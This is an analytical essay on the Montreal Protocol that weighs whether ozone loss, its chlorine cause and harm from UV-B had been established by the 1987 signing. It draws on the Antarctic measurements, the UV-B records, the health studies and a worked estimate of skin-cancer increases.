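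The forecasts were also wrong about the place, altitude, season, speed and size of the first serious ozone loss. Benedick acknowledged in his testimony that the models behind the Protocol had proved unable to predict either the Antarctic hole or the extent of the losses elsewhere. The theory did predict ozone loss, but a 30% loss over Antarctica each spring gives only limited support to a forecast of a few percent worldwide over a century, especially because the mechanism in the forecast could not have produced the Antarctic loss.

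The theory seems to have been good evidence that CFCs were a hazard but poor evidence of how large the hazard was. That would have been enough for a government willing to restrict CFCs as a precaution, since a gas that lasts for a century and destroys ozone warrants caution whether the expected loss is 4% or 16%. A government weighing costs against benefits needed a more stable estimate, because the estimated benefits could change fourfold in five years.

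The Academy's estimates of ozone loss fell from 1979 to 1984 as chemists improved one part of the calculation, but another part was missing. The falling estimates gave the false impression that the problem was shrinking as scientists understood it better. The Academy published its lowest estimate, 2% to 4%, in February 1984. That October, Farman's group measured about 40% less ozone over its Antarctic station than in the 1960s.

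The forecasts also bear on the motive thesis. Governments agreed on binding international limits in 1987, when the standard forecast of ozone loss was about half the Academy's peak estimate from around 1979. If they had simply responded to what theory predicted, the pressure for a treaty should have been greatest around 1979. Slow diplomacy explains some of the delay, but the size of the predicted loss cannot by itself explain the timing of the agreement.

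## What had been measured by the day the Protocol was signed

While the forecasts of global ozone loss were falling, instruments in Antarctica were recording a loss that nobody had forecast. Spring ozone there began to decline in the late 1970s. Scientists took several years to recognise the decline and several more to measure its cause. The table lists the main observations in the order they became available to other scientists.

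| Where | When taken | When made public | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syowa, a Japanese station | 1982 | Conference poster, 1984 | None |
| Halley Bay, a British station | 1957 to 1984 | *Nature*, 16 May 1985 | CFCs rose as ozone fell |
| NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite | October 1983 and 1984 | Conference talk, August 1985 | None |
| McMurdo, an American station | August to October 1986 | *Nature*, 30 July 1987 | Abundant chlorine monoxide at the height of the loss |
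| Aircraft flying from southern Chile | August and September 1987 | Press conference, 30 September 1987 | Chlorine monoxide and ozone measured in the same air |

### Halley Bay

Halley Bay stands on a floating ice shelf at 76° south. *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (Farman, 1977) reports that observers there and at Argentine Islands, another British station about a thousand miles away, had measured ozone regularly since 1957. They used Dobson instruments on the ground, not balloons, as Benedick told the Senate.

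A Dobson instrument compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one of them strongly and the other weakly, so the more ozone there is overhead, the fainter the first becomes relative to the second. If scattering by the air is left aside, the ozone column X is:

X = [ln(I₂/I₁) − K] / (Δα × μ)

Here I₁ is the intensity at the strongly absorbed wavelength and I₂ the intensity at the weakly absorbed one. Δα is the difference in how strongly ozone absorbs them, and μ is the length of the sunlight's path through the ozone layer divided by the length of a vertical path. K is the value that ln(I₂/I₁) would have above the atmosphere. Observers on the ground can't measure K directly, but they can find it by taking readings through a clear day as the sun's height changes. With the right K, the calculated ozone stays roughly constant all day. Farman found in the 1970s that the two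 British stations had used inconsistent values of K for their different instruments, and he recalculated the whole series.

The recalculated figures showed slight downward trends, but the trends at the two stations did not match. Farman told Norton (1999), in *Interview of Joseph Farman*, that he took them for noise. He had some reason to be careful, since he knew of at least one other group that had reported an ozone trend because of a mistake in its own calculations.

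In most years before 1980 the ozone column over Antarctica was about 300 Dobson units in late spring, rose to about 370 in early summer and then fell back, according to the University of Reading. By 1983 the monthly mean in spring had fallen below 200 units. The size of the drop depends on the months and years compared. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* puts the layer over Halley in 1984 at about two thirds of its thickness in earlier decades, while Benedick put the September and October loss at about 40% relative to the 1960s.

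Nobody saw ozone falling as the readings came in, because the readings were not yet ozone values. Observers wrote down dial positions, and the sheets went to Cambridge by ship. Converting each measurement to an ozone amount took about ten minutes with log tables and a slide rule, and the stations made up to a dozen measurements a day. Jonathan Shanklin, who joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977, recalls in the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole* that a large backlog had built up. The backlog happened to cover the years in which ozone fell.

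For an open day at the Survey's headquarters, Shanklin compared a recent year's ozone with values from a decade earlier. He expected the comparison to reassure visitors about spray cans and Concorde, but the recent spring values were lower. Farman thought the year might be a one-off, which was reasonable because spring ozone over Antarctica had always varied greatly with the weather. Shanklin worked backwards through the backlog and found a steady fall when he plotted the lowest springtime value for every year.

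A faulty instrument could have produced a similar plot. Shanklin had taken a new Dobson to Halley in the summer of 1981–82 and run it beside the old one, which let the team check for slow drift. According to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*, the Argentine Islands station had also begun to show a spring decrease. Farman added a chemical explanation, which he thought *Nature* would require.

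*Nature* received the paper on 24 December 1984, accepted it on 28 March 1985 and published it on 16 May. It was still under review when governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March. At least three people in Cambridge knew that Antarctic ozone had fallen by a third or more while Tolba was telling delegates in Vienna that depletion had not yet begun.

In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, and concluded that "possible chemical causes must be considered". They proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to extra chlorine, mainly because the chlorine altered the balance between two nitrogen oxides. They also plotted CFC concentrations, on an inverted scale, against the falling ozone,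 and the two matched closely. The paper established the ozone loss, but the match could not show that CFCs had caused it, because many other things also rose steadily between 1957 and 1984. The proposed chemistry also left out the clouds that later turned out to be essential.

### Syowa

Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had reported low ozone before the British did. He measured it at Syowa, across the continent from the Antarctic Peninsula, from February 1982 to January 1983, and found unusually low values in September and October. He presented the results in a poster at an ozone conference in Greece in 1984 and published them in the proceedings and in a Japanese polar journal.

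Hardly anyone noticed Chubachi's poster. According to Martin Heimann, commenting on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, people at the conference told Chubachi to go back and check his calibration. He had data from one unusual year and no theory to explain it. The poster alone could not show that ozone was declining, because weather might have caused a single low spring. It was still the first public report of the low values, so scientists had observed and presented part of the loss before both the Vienna Convention and the Protocol.

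### Did NASA throw its data away?

Accounts differ on why satellite data did not reveal the ozone hole sooner. Benedick told the Senate that satellite computers were programmed "to automatically reject as anomalies" any readings far below what the models predicted. NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* says instead that the software set the outlying readings aside and people overlooked them. Bhartia and McPeters, two of the scientists who handled the data, dispute both accounts. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), they write that the software flagged the low values, that their team noticed the flags within hours, and that a faulty ground measurement used as a check then delayed them.

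NASA launched the Nimbus-7 satellite in October 1978. Its Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) measured ultraviolet sunlight that the air scattered back to space and produced a daily map of total ozone. Within a year, contaminants had settled on the instrument's optical surfaces. An international panel concluded that TOMS could no longer track the small changes that the models predicted, and the team did not find a way to correct the record until about 1983. Processing was also running about nine months late, so nobody at NASA saw the October 1983 readings until June 1984. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, gives the date as August on RealClimate.

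To calculate the ozone amount, the software compared the reflected light with what the satellite would measure for each of 21 standard ozone profiles, which are typical distributions of ozone with height. Total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The comparison became unreliable if the true amount was far outside that range, so the software flagged any result below 180 units. Benedick was therefore wrong about where the limit came from. NASA scientists had based it on the ozone profiles they had for calibrating the calculation, not on predictions about CFCs.

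In the data for September and October 1983, the flags covered much of Antarctica. The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out because readings elsewhere looked normal. They then compared the satellite's readings with those from a trusted instrument on the ground. The only Antarctic data available came from the American station at the South Pole, whose published values for October 1983 were around 300 units, roughly double the satellite's. Two years later the South Pole group withdrew those values because observers had read the wrong channels on the instrument.

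The team waited for another spring. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent its new readings directly to NASA, and they agreed with the satellite's. In December Bhartia and his colleagues submitted an abstract on "anomalously small ozone densities" to a conference in Prague the following August. The British sent their paper to *Nature* that same December, and neither group seems to have known how far along the other was.

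NASA's satellite team might have learned of the low Halley values in 1983. On 10 October that year Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre, which launched research balloons, reporting values of around 200 units at Halley and asking whether satellites could confirm them. He wondered whether the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón might be responsible. An official replied that he had passed the letter on, but there is no record that it reached the satellite team in Maryland. Shanklin adds on RealClimate that he also wrote to a separate group that coordinated satellite checks, and that "fortunately there was no reply". The satellite team could not have helped him then anyway, because it had not yet processed that spring's data. Nor would a value of 200 have surprised the team, because an earlier satellite instrument had occasionally given such low readings over Antarctica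 since 1970, though nobody knew whether they were errors. The usual statement that no Antarctic reading before 1979 was below 220 units evidently leaves these out.

Not everyone accepts NASA's account. Shanklin, in his National Library of Scotland essay, writes that the Americans missed the hole partly because they had not looked at the data their quality control was rejecting. Farman, in an oral history quoted on RealClimate, said that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking, but he also said, "at least they didn't delete it". Bhartia and McPeters have an obvious interest in the story, and they wrote their account more than thirty years later.

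The December 1984 abstract shows that the NASA team did not ignore or delete the low values, because the team wrote it five months before the British paper appeared. The word "reject" is partly accurate, since the software kept flagged readings out of the normal ozone maps. But NASA kept the measurements, and the team later reprocessed them by extending its standard profiles below 200 units. The story better illustrates the risk of relying on one ground station, since a correct reading from the South Pole in 1983 might have allowed NASA to publish first. It is still told, however, as a warning about computers that ignore the unexpected.

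In Prague in August 1985, Bhartia showed the first satellite map of the ozone hole. The British had measured ozone above two points, and the map showed that the loss covered the continent. Another slide compared maps from 3 October 1979 and 3 October 1983. Ozone had fallen sharply over Antarctica, and in the later map the hole reached the tip of South America. Bhartia told Hansen (*Discovering the ozone hole*, 2012) that the 1981 data contained hints of the hole, but that nobody could have seen it clearly until about 1983.

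Later that month, Bhartia's colleague Donald Heath showed a map at a meeting in Salzburg. Rowland borrowed it and passed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November 1985. The full satellite analysis followed in August 1986. *Nimbus 7 satellite measurements of the springtime Antarctic ozone decrease* (Stolarski, Krueger, Schoeberl and colleagues, 1986) confirmed the British finding. It also showed that most of the loss occurred during September, as the sun returned, and that ozone reached its minimum in mid-October. By August 1986, 13 months before the signing, no one seriously disputed that the loss was real.

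### Solar activity, air motion or chlorine

Scientists still disagreed about the cause, and three explanations had serious support in 1986.

One group of scientists attributed the ozone hole to the sun. Solar activity rises and falls over about eleven years, and it had peaked around 1980. More energetic radiation produces more nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, and in the polar winter these could sink into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. If so, the hole should contain unusually large amounts of nitrogen oxides and should fade as solar activity declined. Shanklin thought the Halley series should have ruled this out from the start, because it covered more than two solar cycles and showed no hole after the earlier peaks. The satellite records were too short for that comparison.

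Other scientists thought that rising air was displacing the ozone and that nothing was destroying it. If the returning sun warmed the polar stratosphere in a new way, air from lower down, which contains little ozone, might rise and push the ozone-rich air out. This explanation appealed to the meteorologists, who knew how strongly winds affect ozone from day to day. Farman objected that weather balloons had shown no change in winds or temperatures over the five years in which ozone fell most steeply. A slow upward drift would be hard to detect in such data, but easier to detect in the composition of the air, because gases that come from the ground, such as nitrous oxide, should be more abundant inside the hole than outside it.

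The chlorine explanation now included reactions on the surface of polar clouds, which Solomon and her colleagues had proposed in June 1986. If they were right, the air inside the hole should contain a lot of chlorine monoxide and very little nitrogen dioxide at the heights where ozone was disappearing. No one had yet looked for chlorine monoxide there in spring.

### McMurdo, 1986

Two months later, at the end of the polar night, Solomon led the four research groups of the National Ozone Expedition to McMurdo, the main American station in Antarctica. A group from the University of Wyoming sent up balloons and found that the ozone loss was concentrated between about 12 and 20 kilometres in altitude. Solomon's group measured visible light from the sky and the moon, and found too little nitrogen dioxide for the solar explanation to be correct. It also found large amounts of chlorine dioxide,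 which forms when chlorine monoxide reacts with bromine monoxide.

Scientists from the State University of New York at Stony Brook used a ground-based receiver to detect the faint radiation that chlorine monoxide emits at a wavelength of about one millimetre. Molecules at higher pressure emit over a wider band of frequencies, so the shape of the signal also indicated roughly how high the gas was. The group found a layer near 20 kilometres with up to a hundred times the normal amount of chlorine monoxide for that height. The gas almost vanished at night, as theory predicted, and it declined in October as the season of rapid ozone loss ended.

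In October 1986, Solomon told reporters from McMurdo that the team believed a chemical process was fundamentally responsible for the hole. Some supporters of the air-motion explanation thought this premature, with some reason. The Stony Brook receiver gave only approximate heights, and only from a single station. Nobody had measured chlorine monoxide and ozone together in the same air, so nobody could show that ozone disappeared where the chlorine was most active. Weather had also affected that year's measurements. Farman (1987), in *Recent measurements of total ozone at British Antarctic Survey stations*, noted that the polar vortex broke down unusually in 1986 and that ozone at Halley behaved untypically as a result.

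The Stony Brook group published its results in *Nature* on 30 July 1987, about seven weeks before the signing. The group had little doubt that chlorine chemistry played a direct and prominent part in forming the hole. The results made the solar explanation very hard to defend, and anyone who attributed the hole to winds alone now had to explain why so much active chlorine was there. They did not rule out a contribution from air motion or show that chlorine accounted for most of the loss.

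### The flights of 1987

In August 1987 more than 100 scientists went south to study the hole, some with aircraft and others with balloons and instruments at ground stations, according to Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988). NASA's two aircraft flew from Punta Arenas, at the southern end of Chile. The ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane with room only for a pilot, carried instruments into the hole at about 18 kilometres. The DC-8, a converted airliner, flew lower with scientists on board, who used lasers and infrared instruments to examine the air above the plane. The ER-2 made twelve flights over Antarctica and the DC-8 made thirteen.

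James Anderson's group at Harvard University built the instrument for chlorine monoxide. Air passed through a duct under the ER-2's wing, and the instrument injected nitric oxide into it, which set off the reaction:

ClO + NO → Cl + NO₂

An ultraviolet lamp then made the freed chlorine atoms glow, and a detector measured the light. The group switched the nitric oxide on and off to distinguish this glow from stray light. Another instrument on the same aircraft measured ozone by its absorption of ultraviolet light, so each chlorine monoxide reading had an ozone reading taken at nearly the same moment. Other instruments measured nitrogen compounds, water vapour and nitrous oxide.

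On 23 August, before the main ozone loss, the ER-2 flew south across the edge of the vortex. Chlorine monoxide rose steeply, while ozone changed little. On a similar flight on 16 September, chlorine monoxide again rose steeply, to around one part per billion, but ozone fell to less than half its level outside the vortex. Near the boundary, even brief rises in one gas matched brief dips in the other. David Fahey, who took part in the campaign, called the graph of the two gases a "smoking gun plot" in *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* (Chemnick, 2022).

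The September graph alone would have been weaker evidence than its name suggests. Two gases can vary in opposite directions at the edge of a vortex merely because the air inside has a different history. The comparison with August rules out that explanation. In August, chlorine monoxide was already high inside the vortex while ozone was still nearly normal, and the ozone then disappeared over the following weeks in the air that contained the chlorine.

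The ER-2 also measured less nitrous oxide inside the vortex than outside, so air had sunk from above during the winter. Winds kept the air isolated and cold, but they could not have removed the ozone by lifting low-ozone air from below, as the air-motion explanation required.

Chemists could also check whether the measurements explained how fast ozone was being lost. In the cycle that Mario and Luisa Molina had proposed, two molecules of chlorine monoxide must meet, so doubling its concentration makes ozone loss about four times as fast. Using the concentrations measured from the ER-2 and reaction rates from the laboratory, chemists could account for most of the observed loss. They published these calculations in full in 1989, after further laboratory work.

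The flight that produced the most famous graph took place on the day governments adopted the Protocol in Montreal, about 10,000 kilometres away. The scientists did not pass their latest findings to the negotiators during the final talks. They announced them at a press conference in Washington on 30 September, two weeks after the signing. According to Benedick, they reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal drop in Antarctic ozone so far. Shanklin says in an essay for the National Library of Scotland that the discovery and "the confirmation that the culprit was indeed the CFCs" both led to the Protocol. For the original agreement, this order is possible only if the confirmation means the ground measurements of 1986. The aircraft results could influence ratification and later amendments, but not the text governments had already adopted.

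### Outside Antarctica

By September 1987, scientists had not established any ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Bhartia's paired maps of 1979 and 1983 showed no visible change there, but a loss of the expected size would have been too small to see on a map. The models behind the first assessments predicted a fall in total ozone of only about 1% per decade, according to Bhartia and McPeters, and the natural variation was much larger.

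The satellite that had mapped the hole was poorly suited to this question. An instrument that drifts by a few percent can still detect a loss of a third, but not a loss of 1%. Heath and others reported a worldwide decline of about 1% a year in Nimbus-7 data, but much of this apparent decline came from a reflecting plate on the satellite that had darkened in the sunlight. Ground stations gave steadier records, but analysts had mostly searched them for a trend that was the same in every season. The Ozone Trends Panel was still re-examining both sets of measurements when governments signed the Protocol.

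The loss had already begun when the Protocol was signed. Bhartia told Hansen that ozone over the middle latitudes fell by at most about 5% between 1970 and 1990, so some of that decline must have happened before the signing. Benedick was right that governments in Montreal had no accepted evidence of it. But the lack of evidence did not show that ozone was intact, and the scientists reworking the records had good reason to suspect that it was not.

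### Timing and attribution

The claim that the Montreal Protocol came before any observed ozone loss is false if it covers ozone anywhere on Earth. Governments adopted the controls 28 months after the British paper on Antarctic ozone loss, two years after the first satellite map and 13 months after NASA's full analysis. Antarctica's small population doesn't change this, because the claim concerns ozone loss, not harm to people. For the middle latitudes alone, the claim is true, because nobody had yet established a loss there.

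The American spray-can ban of 1978 also came before any ozone loss had been recognised. Antarctic ozone may have started to fall by then, but Farman had dismissed the slight trends in his series as noise, and the satellite that later mapped the hole was not launched until that October. The Vienna Convention is harder to classify, even leaving aside its lack of controls. By March 1985 the British and NASA groups had both recognised the loss, and Chubachi had reported low values from Syowa, but the governments that met in Vienna had no published account of a decline.

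Governments signed the Protocol before the cause of the ozone hole was established, if establishing it requires measurements of chlorine and ozone changing together in the same air. Fahey told Chemnick that they signed "without knowing for sure" what was causing the hole, and the dates support him. But instruments had recorded most of the decisive evidence by the day of the signing, and the public announcement came two weeks later.

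*The Antarctic ozone hole*, in Physics Today, notes that scientists were still debating the cause when governments signed the Protocol. But the findings from McMurdo had already made chlorine the leading explanation, and the Stony Brook group had published its case in a July paper. If that paper counts as sufficient proof, the attribution thesis is false for the Protocol. That standard seems too low, because the paper could not show how much of the loss chlorine had caused, but it did give strong reason to expect what the aircraft measurements then showed.

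## What counts as harm: ozone loss, ultraviolet radiation or disease

Chlorine in the stratosphere destroys ozone, and the thinner ozone layer harms people indirectly by letting more UV-B reach the ground. UV-B damages living tissue, and some of that damage leads to illness or death. When governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, scientists had measured the chlorine and the loss of ozone over Antarctica, but not the expected increase in UV-B at the ground or any resulting tissue damage, illness or death. Whether governments acted before harm therefore depends on which of these events counts as harm.

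### The definition in the Vienna Convention

The 1985 Vienna Convention defines "adverse effects" as "changes in the physical environment or biota, including changes in climate" that do significant damage to human health, ecosystems or useful materials (UNEP, *Article 1*).

An adverse effect requires both a change and significant damage from it to people, ecosystems or materials. Thinner ozone and stronger UV-B at the ground are changes in the physical environment, but neither is an adverse effect unless it causes such damage. On this definition, harm begins when UV-B damages living things or makes plastics and paint brittle.

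The Convention's wording is not always consistent with its definition of adverse effects. Two other entries in the same list refer to adverse effects "on the ozone layer", as if the thinning were itself the harm. But the general duty in Article 2 is to protect people and the environment from the adverse effects of activities that modify the ozone layer, which makes the change in ozone the cause of the harm. This fits the definition better, so by the treaty's own standard the ozone hole was harmful only if people or the environment suffered from it.

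### The American UV-B record

The falling UV-B measurements that Benedick cited to the Senate probably came from a network of Robertson-Berger meters in the United States, which had the most extensive UV-B record of the time. In each meter, a filter blocks visible light, the remaining ultraviolet makes a phosphor glow, and a phototube measures the glow. The result is a single number that weights each wavelength roughly by how readily it burns skin. The meter is cheap and can run for years, but a low reading could be due to ozone, cloud or haze.

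Five months after the Protocol was signed, Scotto, Cotton and colleagues published UV-B measurements from eight stations for 1974 to 1985 in *Science* (*Biologically effective ultraviolet radiation*, 1988). They found no increase at any station, and the yearly total of UV-B fell by an average of 0.7% a year. They suggested that weather and pollution in the lower atmosphere block more UV-B than scientists had thought. One of them warned that the good news might be temporary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

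One of the critics' two main objections was that haze had increased around the stations and hidden the effect of thinner ozone. McKenzie, Frederick and colleagues thought this possible in *Ultraviolet Radiation Changes*, a chapter of a 1991 international assessment. They cited a calculation that haze since the industrial revolution had probably reduced UV-B in the northern hemisphere by more than ozone loss had increased it. Ozone pollution near the ground also absorbs UV-B, but they thought it had not increased enough to explain the record. The haze objection accepts that less UV-B reached the meters, so if it is correct, people near the stations were not receiving more UV-B, even if the ozone above them was thinning.

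The other objection was that the meters were inaccurate. Weatherhead, Tiao and colleagues (1997), in *Analysis of long-term behavior of ultraviolet radiation measured by Robertson-Berger meters*, examined 14 stations for 1974 to 1991 and at first found a similar decline, of about 6% a decade. But readings at several stations had shifted abruptly around 1979, possibly because of recalibration. After adjusting for these shifts, they found an increase of about 2% a decade, too small to distinguish from zero. The station logs often recorded no physical reason for a shift, so the right correction was uncertain. Weatherhead and her colleagues concluded that the network's data could not show a long-term trend in either direction.

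Even good meters would have had difficulty detecting the expected increase in ultraviolet radiation. In the 1998 assessment's chapter *Ultraviolet Radiation at the Earth's Surface*, Herman, McKenzie and colleagues estimated that ozone loss at latitudes of 35° to 40° raised sunburning UV by about 2.5% to 3.5% a decade. Detecting this trend requires an instrument that drifts by no more than 1% or 2% a decade, and they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated such stability. Benedick described the evidence of 1987 correctly, but it could not have revealed an increase of this size.

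### The first sound evidence of more UV-B

Over Antarctica, the expected increase in ultraviolet radiation was much larger and easier to detect, but the US National Science Foundation set up its monitoring network there only in 1988. It placed instruments at the South Pole, McMurdo, Palmer Station on the Antarctic Peninsula, and Ushuaia in southern Argentina. These instruments measured each wavelength separately, so scientists could distinguish the effect of ozone loss from that of cloud. Cloud dims all ultraviolet wavelengths by similar amounts, while ozone absorbs mainly the short ones.

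Palmer Station recorded its lowest ozone of 1988 on 19 October. The midday sun was much lower than in December, so light at wavelengths above 315 nanometres was weaker. But at the shorter wavelengths, which do the most damage to cells, it was as strong as in mid-December or stronger. In 1990 the ozone hole lasted into December, when the sun is high and the days are long. On about a fifth of that spring's days at Palmer, the ratio of UV-B at a biologically important wavelength to radiation at longer wavelengths was at least double its normal value. At McMurdo, the radiation that damages cells reached three times its normal strength.

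The first well-documented increase in UV-B over a large city came soon after the Protocol was signed. In December 1987 and January 1988, air from the remains of the ozone hole drifted over Melbourne, and Australian scientists measured higher UV-B as the ozone fell. Their results, published in 1990, were good evidence of a short episode but not of a trend.

At Jungfraujoch, a high observatory in the Swiss Alps, UV-B rose by about 10% a decade between 1981 and 1990, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points. The increase was more than the ozone loss there could explain, and the eruption of El Chichón in 1982 may have distorted the early readings.

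Kerr and McElroy (1993), in *Evidence for Large Upward Trends of Ultraviolet-B Radiation Linked to Ozone Depletion*, reported the first strong evidence, from a populated region over several years, that ozone loss was increasing ultraviolet radiation. They had measured the spectrum of sunlight at Toronto since 1989. Light near 300 nanometres strengthened by 35% a year in winter and 7% a year in summer. Light between 320 and 325 nanometres, where ozone absorbs little, hardly changed, whereas changes in cloud or haze would have affected both bands. Sunburning radiation increased less, because much of it is at longer wavelengths. Kerr told the Los Angeles Times (*Big Rise in UV Rays Linked to Ozone Loss*) that it had increased by nearly 8% over four summers.

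Kerr and McElroy warned that four years of measurements might not represent a long-term change, and they were right. Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, and ozone was unusually low for the next two years. By 1994, both ozone and UV-B at Toronto were close to their earlier levels, so Herman and colleagues called the UV-B increase a perturbation rather than a trend. The Toronto measurements still showed that ozone loss raises UV-B over a populated region, including on cloudy days.

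### Plankton and people

In 1987 biologists had good reason to expect harm from additional UV-B. The radiation caused skin tumours in laboratory mice and slowed the growth of some crops, and skin cancer was more common among light-skinned people who lived nearer the equator. But no one had shown that ozone loss had damaged any living thing outdoors.

Microscopic algae called phytoplankton are the basis of the Southern Ocean's food web. Many grow near the surface at the edge of the melting sea ice in spring, when the Antarctic ozone hole opens. Raymond Smith of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and his colleagues spent six weeks there on a ship in 1990. As the hole moved back and forth overhead, they compared water under thin ozone with water under normal ozone and measured how much UV-B slowed photosynthesis. In *Science* in 1992, they estimated that the hole had reduced the algae's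 growth by at least 6% to 12% during the cruise.

This was direct evidence of biological damage, but it came from one region in one season. Growth also depends on ice, nutrients and how deeply the wind mixes the water, because algae carried below the top few metres escape most of the UV-B. The cruise did not show that less plankton meant fewer krill, the small crustaceans that feed on it, or fewer penguins. The percentage also does not apply to the whole year, since the ozone hole lasts for only part of the growing season.

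The best-known reports of human harm came from Punta Arenas, a Chilean city of about 110,000 people at 53° south, where the edge of the ozone hole sometimes passes overhead. Rumours spread of sheep and cattle going blind, and of eye and skin disease in people. In 1992 American and Chilean researchers, partly funded by the US Environmental Protection Agency, went to investigate. They searched the city's medical records for eye and skin conditions that UV-B might have caused, and their results, published in *Ocular and dermatologic health effects of ultraviolet radiation exposure* (Schein, Vicencio and colleagues, 1995), did not support the rumours. UV-B had been 1.6 to 2.3 times its usual strength on individual days, but this added only 1% to the year's exposure.

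The study covered a small city and conditions that appear soon after exposure. It could not rule out cancers that take decades to develop, or mild sunburn for which people did not see a doctor. Later evidence was mixed. A publication by Tudor Rose reports that more people in Punta Arenas sought treatment for sunburn in the spring of 1999, when ozone was low. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that a Chilean dermatologist had found a 28% increase over seven years in conditions such as cracked skin around the mouth, but it also reported that no study had specifically connected such increases with ozone.

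Tudor Rose also mentions increases in UV-B of up to 38 times. This is compatible with the lack of disease because the figure applies to a narrow band near 296 nanometres, where almost no light normally reaches the ground. Total UV, weighted by its effect on skin, doubled or tripled in October, to about the level of a local summer day. People in the tropics regularly receive more. The hole is more dangerous to southern Chile when it lasts until late spring, because the sun is higher then. In December 2020 Chile's weather service warned of extreme UV in the far south, according to *Persistent extreme ultraviolet irradiance in Antarctica despite the ozone recovery onset*.

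### From a 5% ozone loss to skin cancer

Scientists can calculate the likely health effects of ozone loss before they appear. For example, they can estimate the effects of a 5% thinning of the ozone layer over a temperate country, which is about the most that the middle latitudes lost between 1970 and 1990.

The first step is to find the increase in UV. Ignoring scattered light, the intensity F of sunlight at one wavelength after it passes through the ozone layer is:

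F = F₀ × e^(−αΩ / cos θ)

Here F₀ is the intensity above the ozone, Ω the ozone column, α the strength of absorption at that wavelength, and θ the angle of the sun from the vertical. If Ω falls by 1%, F rises by about αΩ / cos θ percent, a number called the radiation amplification factor (RAF). The RAF was about 7 at 295 nanometres in measurements at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, with the sun at 45°.

Sunburn depends on a range of wavelengths, and ozone absorbs many of them only weakly, so the factor for sunburning UV is much smaller. McKenzie and colleagues reported a value of 1.25, with an uncertainty of 0.20, from clear-sky measurements at Lauder in New Zealand, and a calculated value of 1.1 for 30° north. The measurements at Mauna Loa gave 1.38. For losses larger than a percent or so, the relation is:

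new UV / old UV = (old ozone / new ozone)^RAF

With the Lauder value, a 5% loss gives (1 / 0.95)^1.25 = 1.066, or 6.6% more sunburning UV.

The second step needs a biological amplification factor, the percentage increase in a cancer's incidence for each 1% increase in lifetime UV exposure. Frank de Gruijl and Jan van der Leun of Utrecht University estimated these factors in the early 1990s for the two most common skin cancers. Their estimates were 1.4 ± 0.4 for basal cell carcinoma, which grows slowly and rarely kills, and 2.5 ± 0.7 for squamous cell carcinoma, which is more likely to spread.

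Basal cell carcinoma: 1.066^1.4 = 1.09, or 9% more cases

Squamous cell carcinoma: 1.066^2.5 = 1.17, or 17% more cases

Uncertainty in the biological factors alone widens these results to ranges of about 7–12% and 12–23%. *Epidemiology of Skin Cancer*, a review of environmental causes, puts the US rate of these cancers at about 232 per 100,000 people. If four in five are basal cell carcinomas, the 5% ozone loss would add about 25 cases per 100,000 each year. The review gives rates of around 2,000 per 100,000 in Queensland, Australia, so where people live and how they behave in the sun can affect rates far more than a 5% change in ozone.

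These increases apply only to people who spend their whole lives under the thinner ozone layer, because the risk depends on decades of exposure. If the 5% loss built up evenly between 1980 and 1990, someone aged 60 in 1990 would have lived for fifty years under normal ozone and ten under an average of about 3% more UV. This would raise their lifetime dose by only about 0.5%. If every year of exposure counted equally and took effect at once, their risk of squamous cell carcinoma would be 1% to 2% higher, not 17%. In reality, most of the tumours caused by those ten years would appear after 1990. A child born in 1990 would receive more of the additional UV, but would not reach 60 until 2050, when ozone over temperate countries should be back to its 1980 level.

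### Why nobody can count the deaths

A skin cancer caused by ozone loss looks like any other skin cancer, so doctors cannot tell which patients would have stayed healthy under an intact ozone layer. Researchers can only compare the number of cases in a whole population with an estimate of how many would have occurred without ozone loss.

Skin cancer rates in many countries were already rising when the ozone layer began to thin. People took more holidays in the sun, wore less on the beach and lived longer, and doctors found more tumours. An increase of 1% or 2% from ozone loss would be undetectable among these changes. Many cancer registries also leave out the two most common types of skin cancer. Melanoma is rarer and causes most of the deaths, but its relation to UV is harder to calculate because the timing and pattern of exposure seem to matter as well as the total amount.

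Estimates of deaths come from a chain of models. One calculates how much ozone would have been lost with a given amount of CFCs, the next how much UV would have reached the ground, and others how many people would have developed cancer and died. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* covers the first two steps, comparing the real atmosphere with what it would have been without the Protocol. Errors at one step carry over to the next, and the modeller has to make assumptions about how people will dress and behave decades from now.

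Deaths estimated this way can still be real. Epidemiologists estimate deaths from air pollution in much the same way, and few doubt that air pollution kills. But governments can observe a fall in ozone and respond with a treaty, while they can only estimate these deaths. If they wait until doctors have clearly observed deaths from ozone loss, they may never act.

### Was the ozone hole itself the harm?

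Some would count the damage to the ozone layer as harm in itself, whether or not it led to more ultraviolet radiation or disease. An engineer calls a sea wall damaged when it cracks, before any water comes through. One could reasonably count the Antarctic ozone loss as the harm the treaty was meant to prevent, since its purpose was to protect the ozone layer.

The usual objection to counting ozone loss itself as harm is that the ozone layer matters only because of what it protects. Few people live under the Antarctic ozone hole, and the ozone returns each summer. The hole mattered to people elsewhere because it suggested that CFCs might cause serious ozone losses over their own countries.

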